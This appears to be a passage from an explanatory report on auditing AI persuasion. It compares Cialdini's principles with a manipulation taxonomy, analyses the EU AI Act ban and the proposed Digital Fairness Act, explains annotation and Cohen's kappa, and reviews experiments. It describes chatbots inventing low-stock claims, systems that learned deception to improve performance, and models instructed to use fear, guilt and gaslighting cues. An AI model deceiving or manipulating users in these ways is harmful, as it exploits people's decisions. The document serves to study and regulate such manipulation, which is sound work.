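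El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may explain the proven health benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their body. The researchers' distinction between process harm and outcome harm is easier to apply. Process harm is damage to someone's ability to decide for themselves, and manipulation always causes some. Outcome harm results from the decision, and it can follow from either rational persuasion or manipulation.

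A user who books because of the false stock figure and enjoys the weekend has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. The harm is only in the outcome when a user hurries because of the true figure and can't get a refund after their plans change. Cialdini's test, like the definition of manipulation, deals with the process, so a chatbot that uses only true claims could pass it and still sell subscriptions to people who can't afford them.

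El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Counting calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already too thin. Outcomes also have many causes besides the conversation. An auditor therefore has good practical reasons to start with the process, which leaves evidence in transcripts and stock records, but these reasons don't show that process harm is worse than outcome harm. Most people would rather be told a small lie about hotel rooms, which is a process harm, than lose their savings because of an honest argument.

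### How the seven principles fit

El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms of AI persuasion and rank them by the risk of process harm. They cite Cialdini on similarity and liking but don't systematically compare the mechanisms with his principles, so the matches in the last column are interpretations.

| Mechanism | What it includes | Risk | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, posing as a human, realistic synthetic content | Higher | Authority, if the expertise is fake |
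| Manipulative strategies | Pressure to conform, fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating, threats, empty promises | Higher | Social proof; unity, if it sets "us" against "them" |
| Anthropomorphism | A human name, saying "I", simulated emotion | Intermediate | None |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, shared interests, mirroring, flattery, agreeing with the user | Intermediate | Liking; unity |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, decoy options, framing as a loss, cherry-picking | Intermediate | Scarcity, if the chatbot stresses what the user could lose |
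| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views or personality | Lower | None |

El-Sayed and colleagues' six mechanisms don't include reciprocity or commitment. The closest to reciprocity is the promise of a reward, which is a payment, not a favour. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long conversations let a system persuade people in steps too small to notice. This could describe foot-in-the-door, but none of the six mechanisms covers it. An auditor who used only their list could miss both the free itinerary and the thumbs-up that precedes a sales offer.

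An auditor who used only Cialdini's seven principles would also miss gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality), threats, scapegoating, pre-set defaults and decoy options, as well as chatbots that pretend to be human or leave out the most important facts. The principles don't cover personalisation either, because it is a way of choosing and adapting an appeal. El-Sayed and colleagues rate personalisation as low-risk by itself but note that it can make other mechanisms more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people.

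Some of the placements are debatable. El-Sayed and colleagues count statements about what most other people do as pressure to conform, which puts them in the same high-risk group as threats. A false claim about other customers belongs there, but a true one can be useful evidence. If most visitors to Lisbon book the castle tour in advance, a user planning a visit would want to know. They list authority only in its fake form. It isn't clear why honest social proof should be riskier than honest authority, and the placement would make an ordinary shop's star ratings and bestseller lists look alarming in an audit.

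The classification can also depend on why a technique works. Door-in-the-face belongs among the manipulative strategies if it works through guilt, since El-Sayed and colleagues put guilt appeals there, but it has no place on their list if it works through reciprocity. They say their ranking is "not an exact science" and is meant only to help decide which mechanisms to tackle first. It is good enough for that, but an auditor shouldn't treat a high rank as a judgment of a particular message.

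### Google DeepMind's definition in 2026

Google DeepMind has since adopted a narrower definition for its safety work. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices.

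Each definition requires both a certain kind of process and a certain kind of outcome, so some cases fit neither. The false stock figure that leads to an enjoyable weekend is manipulation in the 2024 sense, but not harmful manipulation in the 2026 sense. A true figure that hurries someone into a trip they can't afford is neither harmful manipulation nor beneficial persuasion.

The narrower definition makes sense for a company that is mainly looking for severe risks. Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models. The category, which King calls exploratory, covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company's tests measure propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (whether those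 tactics change what people think or do).

A capability threshold of this kind does little to show whether a model will sell honestly. A model far below it could still invent a shortage of hotel rooms every day, and exceeding it wouldn't prevent a model from running an entirely honest travel service. A company that builds a sales chatbot on someone else's model therefore needs its own rule for how the chatbot reports availability.

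### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban started to apply on 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy. The European Commission published guidelines on it the same month, and there is a later version, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), dated 29 July. They are not binding, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. The February text breaks the ban into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

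1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

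The false stock figure meets the first condition because the travel company uses the chatbot. It probably meets the second too, since the guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

The ban doesn't require anyone to have intended the deception. The guidelines say it may cover a system that learned to deceive because deceiving improved its performance, as the prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues did. But they make an allowance for a system that only makes occasional mistakes, especially if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. A chatbot that occasionally misreads a booking record might therefore fall outside the ban, but the ban would probably cover one that has learned from its sales figures that inventing shortages fills rooms.

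The third condition is harder to meet. The European Commission requires a substantial effect on people's ability to decide, beyond that of lawful persuasion. Authorities would normally assess how the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it targets, and they don't have to wait for the effect to occur. A company could argue in its defence that low-stock messages had only a small effect on sales in Qubit's online experiments. But the consumer law the guidelines draw on does not require proof that a certain percentage of people acted differently, so a small average effect wouldn't be conclusive.

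The company's practice would probably not meet the fourth condition, significant harm, because a user who books a €120 room a week too early loses little. The guidelines' examples of significant harm are far more serious: a chatbot that sells fraudulent products and causes large losses, a well-being chatbot that pushes people into dangerous exercise, and a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. The guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be significant in each case, so a small loss to each of many thousands of customers may not be enough.

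The lie about the rooms probably escapes the ban, and the petition and the free itinerary are even less likely to fall under it. Someone who has tapped a thumbs-up knows as much about the subscription as they did before, so it would be hard to argue that the tap impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The ban is deliberately narrow because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

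The Act also has a research exemption that lets developers experiment with manipulative techniques before a system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tried out harmful deceptive messages on its customers could not defend itself by calling the trial an experiment.

### Deceptive interfaces and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law is better suited to dealing with a false stock figure. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't have, and it doesn't require significant harm. The European Commission, citing the EU's Court of Justice, says even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. That might cover the chatbot that mentioned the last two rooms but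 not the 40 next door, an omission Cialdini's test allows.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, but it adds little in the case of the travel chatbot. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. A company selling its own subscriptions on its website is probably not a platform, and the directive already covers misleading sales messages.

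On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader rule in the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would prohibit traders from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. Like the directive, and unlike the AI Act, the prohibition would not require significant harm.

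An annex to the proposal would list designs that are illegal in all circumstances. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports ten, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. If the proposal passes in this form, nobody will need to show that the false message about the hotel influenced anyone. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the most serious cross-border cases.

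The Commission could also add designs to this list without new legislation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that power but think it should cover the whole blacklist of unfair practices, not just the digital ones. They leave open how well the proposal would protect people who deal with AI agents. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

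None of this is law yet. In mid-November the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not yet taken positions, and the proposed rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. As of December 2026, the rules that apply are the AI Act's ban, Article 25 and the 2005 directive.

A blacklist works best for practices that are wrong in any context, such as giving a false stock figure. It would be much harder to write an entry for the free itinerary or the sincere petition without also banning generosity and ordinary campaigning. To act against either, a regulator would probably have to rely on the general prohibition and show that the gift or the small request manipulated people in that particular case.

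## Labelling the principles in AI conversations

Auditors label a chatbot's conversations by reading a sample, or having a language model read it, and marking where the chatbot uses each principle or technique. A regulator needs this evidence to argue that a chatbot manipulates people with gifts or small requests. The labels measure how often the chatbot uses the principles and techniques (propensity), but not how well they work (efficacy) or whether the chatbot's claims are true.

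Auditors often choose Cialdini's principles for practical reasons. An annotator can keep seven labels in mind, but probably not the 42 strategies that Wei and colleagues checked for. Many annotators already know the principles. Researchers have also run experiments on them for decades, so an auditor who finds foot-in-the-door in a sales chat has a rough idea of how much difference it could make. Readers can compare audits that use the same labels, provided the auditors defined them the same way.

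### From conversations to rates

An auditor first decides which conversations to label. A company can draw a random sample from its own logs, but outsiders usually have to generate conversations. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums into questions. A language model then played users with 15 styles of replying. The researchers tested five chatbots, each with plain instructions and with instructions to be persuasive, producing 6,000 conversations.

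Generated conversations are cheap to produce and don't expose anyone's private messages, but the rates measured in them depend heavily on the questions asked. With plain instructions, the chatbots used encouragement in 53.1% of their messages about mental health, compared with 19.6% of messages overall.

The next step is to write a codebook that gives each label a definition, an example that counts, a near miss that doesn't, and a rule for doubtful cases. It also has to specify whether annotators label sentences, messages or whole conversations, and whether they can give more than one label. A trial run helps find overlapping labels. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* started with 45 strategies and merged some after a trial, which left 41.

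At least two people then label the same conversations separately, compare their answers and revise the codebook. They should do the final check on conversations they haven't used for the revision. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues did this in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism. They developed their rules on 38 transcripts and tested a model's labelling on another 19, where it agreed with the human labels 92.1% of the time on average. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of comments by covert AI agents, a model's labels matched those of two human annotators in 94.7% and 96.0% of cases. But the researchers had used the same comments to revise their definitions, so they treat these figures as an upper bound.

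A model can label thousands of messages, but its mistakes affect every rate calculated from those labels. Poungpeth and colleagues tested three models with various settings on 53 messages that two people had labelled. The best had a precision of 58.3%, which suggests that about four in ten of its labels matched neither person's. That model then labelled 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot messages as containing at least one persuasive technique. This result is less alarming than it sounds because the techniques included logical appeals, which the model found in 68.9% of messages. Almost any explanation would qualify. Poungpeth and colleagues also note that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

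The last step is to report a rate for each label, along with the unit, the sample size and how well annotators agreed on that label.

### One conversation, two sets of labels

In this invented conversation with the travel chatbot, an annotator labels each of the chatbot's messages without seeing the others.

| Message | Labels |
|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for a weekend plan for Lisbon. | User message |
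| 2. The chatbot provides a plan and asks for a thumbs-up if it looks good. | None |
| 3. The user taps the thumbs-up. | User message |
| 4. The chatbot compliments the user's taste and mentions that most visitors book the castle in advance. | Liking; social proof |
| 5. The user asks whether the chatbot can book tickets. | User message |
| 6. The chatbot explains that it books tickets for subscribers and asks the user to subscribe for €40 a year. | None |

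An annotator who reads the whole conversation will also find foot-in-the-door. The chatbot made a small request in message 2, the user granted it in message 3, and the chatbot made its target request in message 6. No single message contains the technique. If the chatbot had asked for the subscription first and the thumbs-up last, the labels in the table would be the same, but the conversation would not contain foot-in-the-door.

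Techniques that span several messages need their own labelling rules. If the user had ignored the request for a thumbs-up, the chatbot would still have attempted foot-in-the-door, so annotators should record the attempt and the user's answer separately. The free plan might also count as reciprocity, since the chatbot provided it before asking for money. A codebook could exclude the plan by restricting reciprocity to things the user didn't ask for. However, people may also feel they owe something for help they requested.

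A model that labels conversations needs enough of each one as context. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, the models received up to five earlier turns with each message. Five turns would be enough to connect the request in message 6 with the one in message 2, but not if ten messages separated them. The models also gave each message a single label, so they could have labelled message 4 as liking or social proof, but not both.

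### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators check 200 chatbot messages for scarcity, and each finds it in six.

| | Second annotator: scarcity | Second annotator: no scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: scarcity | 1 | 5 |
| First annotator: no scarcity | 5 | 189 |

The labellers agree on 190 of the 200 messages, or 95%, but for 189 of those they agree that scarcity is absent. They agree on only one of the 11 messages that at least one of them marked as using scarcity.

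Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator had marked as many messages as they did, but at random. Each marked 3% of the messages. By chance, both would mark a given message with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409, so p_e is 0.9418. Kappa is then (0.95 - 0.9418) / (1 - 0.9418), or 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each annotator had given the label to half of the messages, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

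An annotator who marked nothing would agree with either of these two on 97% of messages, more often than the two agree with each other, but kappa would be 0 in both cases.

With so few cases, kappa is also unstable. If the annotators had agreed on two scarcity messages instead of one, while still marking six each, kappa would be 0.31. An auditor can get a steadier figure by adding messages likely to contain scarcity, such as those with "only" or "last". The auditor should still estimate how common scarcity is from the random sample alone. Kappa depends on how common a label is, so the figure from the enlarged set isn't comparable with one from ordinary conversations.

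The same problem affects very common labels. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people rated medical conversations on several scales. On one, the two groups gave identical scores 97.05% of the time, but kappa was -0.01 because over 90% of the conversations got the same score.

Disagreement can also come from a vague definition. For *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three people checked 24 chatbot outputs for manipulative patterns. Their agreement, measured with a kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.630 for policing the user's tone but only 0.111 for sycophancy. The annotators often noticed sycophancy but disagreed about how much agreeableness was "excessive". The label was also very common, which lowered kappa. A codebook for liking could avoid part of this problem by asking whether the chatbot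 praised the user, rather than whether it praised them too much.

An agreement score averaged over all labels can hide poor agreement on some of them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, agreement between the two people who labelled messages (measured by kappa) was .847 when the researchers pooled all their decisions, which gave common techniques the most weight, but .597 when every technique counted equally. Both figures may overstate agreement, since Poungpeth and colleagues appear to have calculated them after the two had discussed their disagreements.

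### Three studies that used Cialdini's principles

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, asked 20 models for their thoughts on every possible change of religion between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and got 3,640 answers. A model rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). To check the ratings, six people rated 28 of the answers, four from each level, and highlighted the passages that had most influenced them.

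One researcher then looked for Cialdini's seven principles in the highlighted passages. Commitment and consistency appeared in 23 of the 28 answers, authority in 17, social proof in 9 and liking in 7. Reciprocity, scarcity and unity did not appear.

These counts are not rates for all 3,640 answers, because taking four answers from each level gives unusually strong encouragement and discouragement as much weight as ordinary advice, and because the highlighted passages are the most likely places to find persuasion. Even if the 28 answers were a random sample, the 95% interval for commitment and consistency would run from about 64% to 92%, and a principle that never appeared could still be present in up to 12% of answers. Agreement between annotators also cannot be measured, because there was only one.

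*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks in which some AI agents tried to persuade others on policy questions, such as whether to tax carbon emissions. A classifier built on GPT-5-mini checked the persuaders' messages for six of Cialdini's seven principles, leaving out unity. It found commitment in 74.7% of messages, social proof in 49.6% and reciprocity in 16.5%.

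The classifier also labelled the plans that the agents wrote before acting. Social proof appeared in 84.8% of plans, far more often than in the messages. An auditor who read only a model's plans would therefore overestimate how much social proof its audience saw.

Two people reviewed the classifier's answers for 50 messages, one principle at a time, and judged 87.3% of the answers correct. The figure ranged from 81% for liking to 91% for social proof. The reviewers didn't know which model had written each message, but they saw the classifier's answer before judging it, which probably made them more likely to agree. The result is a simple percentage, not a kappa, so it doesn't correct for chance agreement.

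Errors of this size can greatly distort the measured rate of an uncommon principle. Across all six principles, the reviewers accepted 86.2% of the classifier's answers that a principle was present and 88.2% of its answers that one was absent. If the same percentages applied to reciprocity, about 2 percentage points of its 16.5% rate would be false alarms, but the classifier would have missed reciprocity in another 10% of messages. The true rate would then be about 24%.

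In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models, all now outdated, to change someone's mind on controversial topics such as the death penalty, using either emotional or rational arguments. Four researchers separately labelled 517 of the answers for six of Cialdini's principles, again leaving out unity. A principle counted as present if at least three of the four had marked it.

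Social proof was the most common principle, at 59%, followed by authority (45.6%), commitment and consistency (41.8%), liking (27.1%), scarcity (8.3%) and reciprocity (1.9%). Models used social proof, commitment, liking and scarcity more often when instructed to be emotional, while most models relied on authority and social proof when instructed to use rational arguments.

The table shows the rates for three principles in each study.

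| Principle | Faith guidance | Agent networks | Twelve models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment and consistency | 82% | 74.7% | 41.8% |
| Social proof | 32% | 49.6% | 59% |
| Reciprocity | 0% | 16.5% | 1.9% |

The two studies differ too much to show that models rely on commitment twice as much when asked about religion as when arguing about the death penalty. Only the faith study asked for advice without telling the models to persuade anyone. The studies also used different counting rules. If each annotator has an even chance of seeing commitment in a borderline answer, a single annotator will mark half of such answers, but at least three out of four annotators will mark the same answer only 31% of the time.

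The choice of unit can matter even more, because a principle that is rare among sentences can still appear in most conversations. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a model labelled individual sentences in three persuasion scenarios and found commitment in 0.2% to 3.2% of them. If 3% of sentences contain commitment and they are scattered at random, about 70% of 40-sentence conversations will contain at least one.

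The sentence labels also varied with the setting. Scarcity appeared in 15.0% of sentences in the hotel scenario and almost never in the donation scenario. Its absence from the religious advice is therefore very weak evidence of how often a travel chatbot would use it.

### The same label with different meanings

Wei and colleagues define reciprocity as adapting to the other person's arguments or style. This is closer to Cialdini's principle of liking, since it makes the two people seem alike. The difference can easily mislead readers, because Wei and colleagues adapted their list from one that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, which Poungpeth and colleagues also used. Poungpeth and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash used reciprocity 7.5 percentage points more than the average model. A reader who knows Cialdini's book might imagine a chatbot that does favours before asking for something,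 when it may only have matched the user's tone.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* labels reciprocity separately from "pre-giving", a name that suggests the gift before a request that Cialdini describes. Its example of reciprocity is a persuader who says "I will match your donation myself". This persuader gives only if the other person does, so the offer is closer to the luggage tag promised to Texas alumni if they donated. *Persuasion Index* (2026) includes direct promises and mutual benefit in its measures of reciprocity, but these could describe almost any honest sale.

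The 41-strategy list splits up or moves other principles. It puts liking under "call to action" and door-in-the-face under commitment, although Cialdini explains that technique by reciprocity. It has separate labels for authority, expertise and credibility. The authority label applies to 7 of the 10,600 messages and the credibility label to 683, so someone who looked up only "authority" would conclude that persuaders hardly ever appealed to authority.

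Some researchers use other categories instead of Cialdini's principles. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses the classical categories of logos (reasoning and evidence), pathos (emotion) and ethos (credibility). Ethos covers most of what Cialdini means by authority, but also includes personal experience. Reciprocity and scarcity don't clearly fit any of the three categories.

Even with identical definitions, different models can find the same strategy at very different rates. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* used three models to label the same 1,017 conversations with the same prompt. One found attempts to induce guilt in 104 conversations, and the others in 35 and 36. All three agreed on only 16. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 for individual strategies, and from 0.66 to 0.75 for the distinction between messages that were persuasive and those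 that just kept the conversation going. An auditor who changes the labelling model between two audits could therefore mistake a change in labelling for a change in the chatbot.

### Is every first step a commitment?

Commitment is the most common label in the faith study and also the most questionable. Israelsen and colleagues applied it when a model encouraged small, easy steps, such as reading religious texts, attending a service or talking to a religious leader. They reason that such steps may gradually make people more invested in changing religion.

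But these are also sensible suggestions for anyone considering a new religion. Reading its texts or meeting its members could just as easily put them off. Much good advice begins with a small step, whether the user wants to learn to cook or find a therapist. If every such suggestion counts as commitment, a high rate of commitment may show only that the chatbot gives practical advice.

The objection doesn't apply to all 23 answers, because the category also includes appeals to consistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, described a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith as "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past", which presents the user's existing beliefs as a reason to make the change. Israelsen and colleagues counted commitment and consistency together, so their total doesn't show how many answers contained only a suggested first step.

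A stricter codebook could use four rules:

1. Identify the target request. Label a small request as commitment only if the chatbot later asks for something larger, and quote both requests. Otherwise, label it "first step".
2. Check whether the user's own task requires the step. A chatbot needs travel dates to plan a trip, so asking for them doesn't count, but it doesn't need a thumbs-up.
3. Label an appeal to consistency only if the chatbot uses something the user has said, done or believed as a reason to agree. Quote the words.
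4. Try the opposite case. If the chatbot suggests similar first steps to users who are leaning the other way, treat them as general advice.

The faith study suits the fourth rule because it includes every move in both directions. If a model suggests that both a Catholic drawn to Buddhism and a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism attend services, it probably gives everyone the same advice. If it suggests this to only one of them, it may be steering people.

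These rules only partly answer the objection. The travel company may use the thumbs-up to improve its plans, and no transcript can show whether it would have asked for one anyway. The first rule will also miss a target request that arrives a week later by email, even though foot-in-the-door can still work after a delay. Someone who attends a service may feel committed even if the chatbot never asks for anything more.

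An auditor can reduce the problem by reporting two rates, one for all suggested first steps and one for those followed by a larger target request. If a chatbot suggests a first step in 80% of conversations but follows it with a target request in only 5%, the auditor should review those 5% first.

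## Testing whether a technique changes what people do

An auditor may find that 5% of the travel chatbot's conversations contain a small request followed by a subscription offer. That figure doesn't show how many users subscribed because of the small request. To find out, someone has to make the request to some users, withhold it from others and compare how many in each group subscribe.

### Manipulative cues in nine experiments

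In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both how often manipulative cues appeared and what effects they had. Their nine experiments for Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, this was their view of a policy, how they would split an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group chatted with a model instructed to move them towards one side and to use manipulative cues. Another chatted with a model that had the same kind of hidden goal, but with no instructions to use the cues and an instruction not to deceive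 anyone. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

The eight cues come from the 2024 DeepMind taxonomy. They are appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, blaming or maligning another group, making people doubt the information around them, making them doubt their own perception, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Only the last two are close to Cialdini's principles.

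On public policy, 30.3% of messages from the model instructed to use the cues contained at least one, compared with 8.8% of messages from the model given only a goal.

Afterwards, participants could take an action such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The organisations and products did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end. The percentages below come from the study's published counts.

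| Outcome | Chat, told to use cues | Chat, goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened their preference | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
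| Finance: invested their bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened their preference | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The switching figures cover only people who began on the other side. The strengthening figures cover everyone else and count people who moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

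On public policy, the instruction to use cues more than tripled the cue rate but did not significantly change any of the four outcomes. The gap in petition signing between the two chat groups was about 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The extra cues may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

The instruction did make a significant difference to three of the eight outcomes in finance and health, which were belief strengthening in finance and both belief measures in health. No action differed significantly between the two chat groups in any domain. Akbulut and colleagues measured cue rates only on public policy, because they had checked their labelling model only there, so nobody knows how far the rates differed where the instruction helped. They conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, which fits these mixed results.

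They also found that people changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the model maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to fear when a user resists, which would make these appeals look ineffective even if they helped.

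The cue rates are uncertain. The labelling model correctly classified 94.8% of clear examples, but it agreed with human reviewers on only 57.3% of a harder set of messages that an earlier version had flagged.

The petition result also depends partly on belief, because participants saw only the petition that matched their final view, and a signature counted only if it supported the model's side. Assuming everyone who began on the model's side stayed there, 77% of the group exposed to the most cues ended on that side, compared with 69% of the card readers. Among those who ended on that side, 52% of the group exposed to the most cues and 49% of the card readers signed. More than half of the extra signatures could therefore have come from the chat changing people's beliefs rather than making them more willing to act on those beliefs.

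Results differed between countries too, especially between India and the other two. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but took action more often. But these comparisons pool all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they don't show that the chatbot had more influence in India.

### Strategies in donation conversations

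*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* also looks for a link between strategy and outcome in the PersuasionForGood conversations. Its main labelling model classified 45 of the persuaders' 10,600 messages (0.4%) as foot-in-the-door, 88 (0.8%) as reciprocity, 17 as door-in-the-face and two as scarcity.

The strategies a persuader used were very weak predictors of whether the listener donated. The researchers grouped the 41 strategies into 11 categories and measured how well these predicted donations with a pseudo-R², which compares a model's fit with that of a model that uses only the overall donation rate. The pseudo-R² was about 0.015, where 0 means no improvement. Given one conversation that ended in a donation and one that didn't, a model using the categories would correctly identify which was which 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Adding how positive and how interested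 the listener sounded raised the pseudo-R² to 0.082.

Explaining little of the variation in who donated is weak evidence against any particular technique, because a rare technique can't explain much even if it works. If foot-in-the-door appeared in 45 of the 1,017 conversations and raised the donation rate in those by 14 points, it would still explain only about 0.3% of the variation. Comparing donation rates with and without the technique would probably miss the effect too, because with 45 conversations in one group, the effect would have to be about 21 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

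Two strategies, guilt and reciprocity, did stand out. Listeners donated in 32.7% of the conversations where the persuader tried to make them feel guilty, compared with 56.0% of the others. For reciprocity, the figures were 72.2% and 52.2%. But the strategies were not randomly assigned. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 45.9% of listeners donated, compared with 15.6% when it first appeared late. Persuaders probably turned to guilt when they were already failing. Reciprocity may have the opposite problem, because a persuader is more likely to offer to match a donation when the listener already seems willing.

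### Facts against named strategies

Random assignment avoids this problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or show that other people agreed.

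The prompt for facts did best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt. The prompt about other people's agreement, the closest to one of Cialdini's principles, can't have beaten the plain prompt by more than 1.4 points, which was the second-best prompt's margin. The prompts for moral values and deep canvassing did worse than the plain one.

The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

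But they randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that produces more facts may also produce longer or clearer arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing the claims themselves. They restricted some models to human message length and speed. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models moved opinions by 4.2 points less. That fits the explanation, although message length and speed also changed.

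The facts don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, prompting one version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Fabrication doesn't seem to be why people were persuaded, because telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. An auditor who labelled only Cialdini's principles would miss both the large number of claims and the errors in them.

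These experiments measured opinions, and the results for actions look different. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by an average of 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

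Supplying facts about the issue was now the weakest of eight strategies, adding 16.2 points. "Commitment escalation", which judging by its name is the closest to foot-in-the-door, added 20.6 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

Conditions that changed opinions more did not produce more signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects across 15 conditions was .05. With so few conditions, the 95% interval runs from about -.47 to .55, so there could still be a moderate link. But a prompt that changes people's opinions won't necessarily get them to buy a subscription.

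### What is left for the principles to explain

Cialdini's principles are about getting people to say yes, so the success of facts in changing opinions is only a weak objection to them. The petition experiment is a fairer test, and the principles played only a small role in it. Almost any persuasive conversation got many more people to sign, and the best and worst strategies were 7.5 points apart. Commitment escalation beat facts about the issue by 4.4 points and the average persuasive conversation by about one. This is consistent with the older foot-in-the-door experiments, which compared the technique with simply asking. A technique may add less when a model already has several minutes to make its case.

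The principles may matter more among people who already support the cause. The conversations changed opinions mainly among non-supporters but increased signing mainly among supporters. A supporter who hasn't got round to signing doesn't need more facts about the issue, but might sign if offered a small first step or a plan. The principles could also matter more when a request is trivial or the chatbot has only one sentence to make it.

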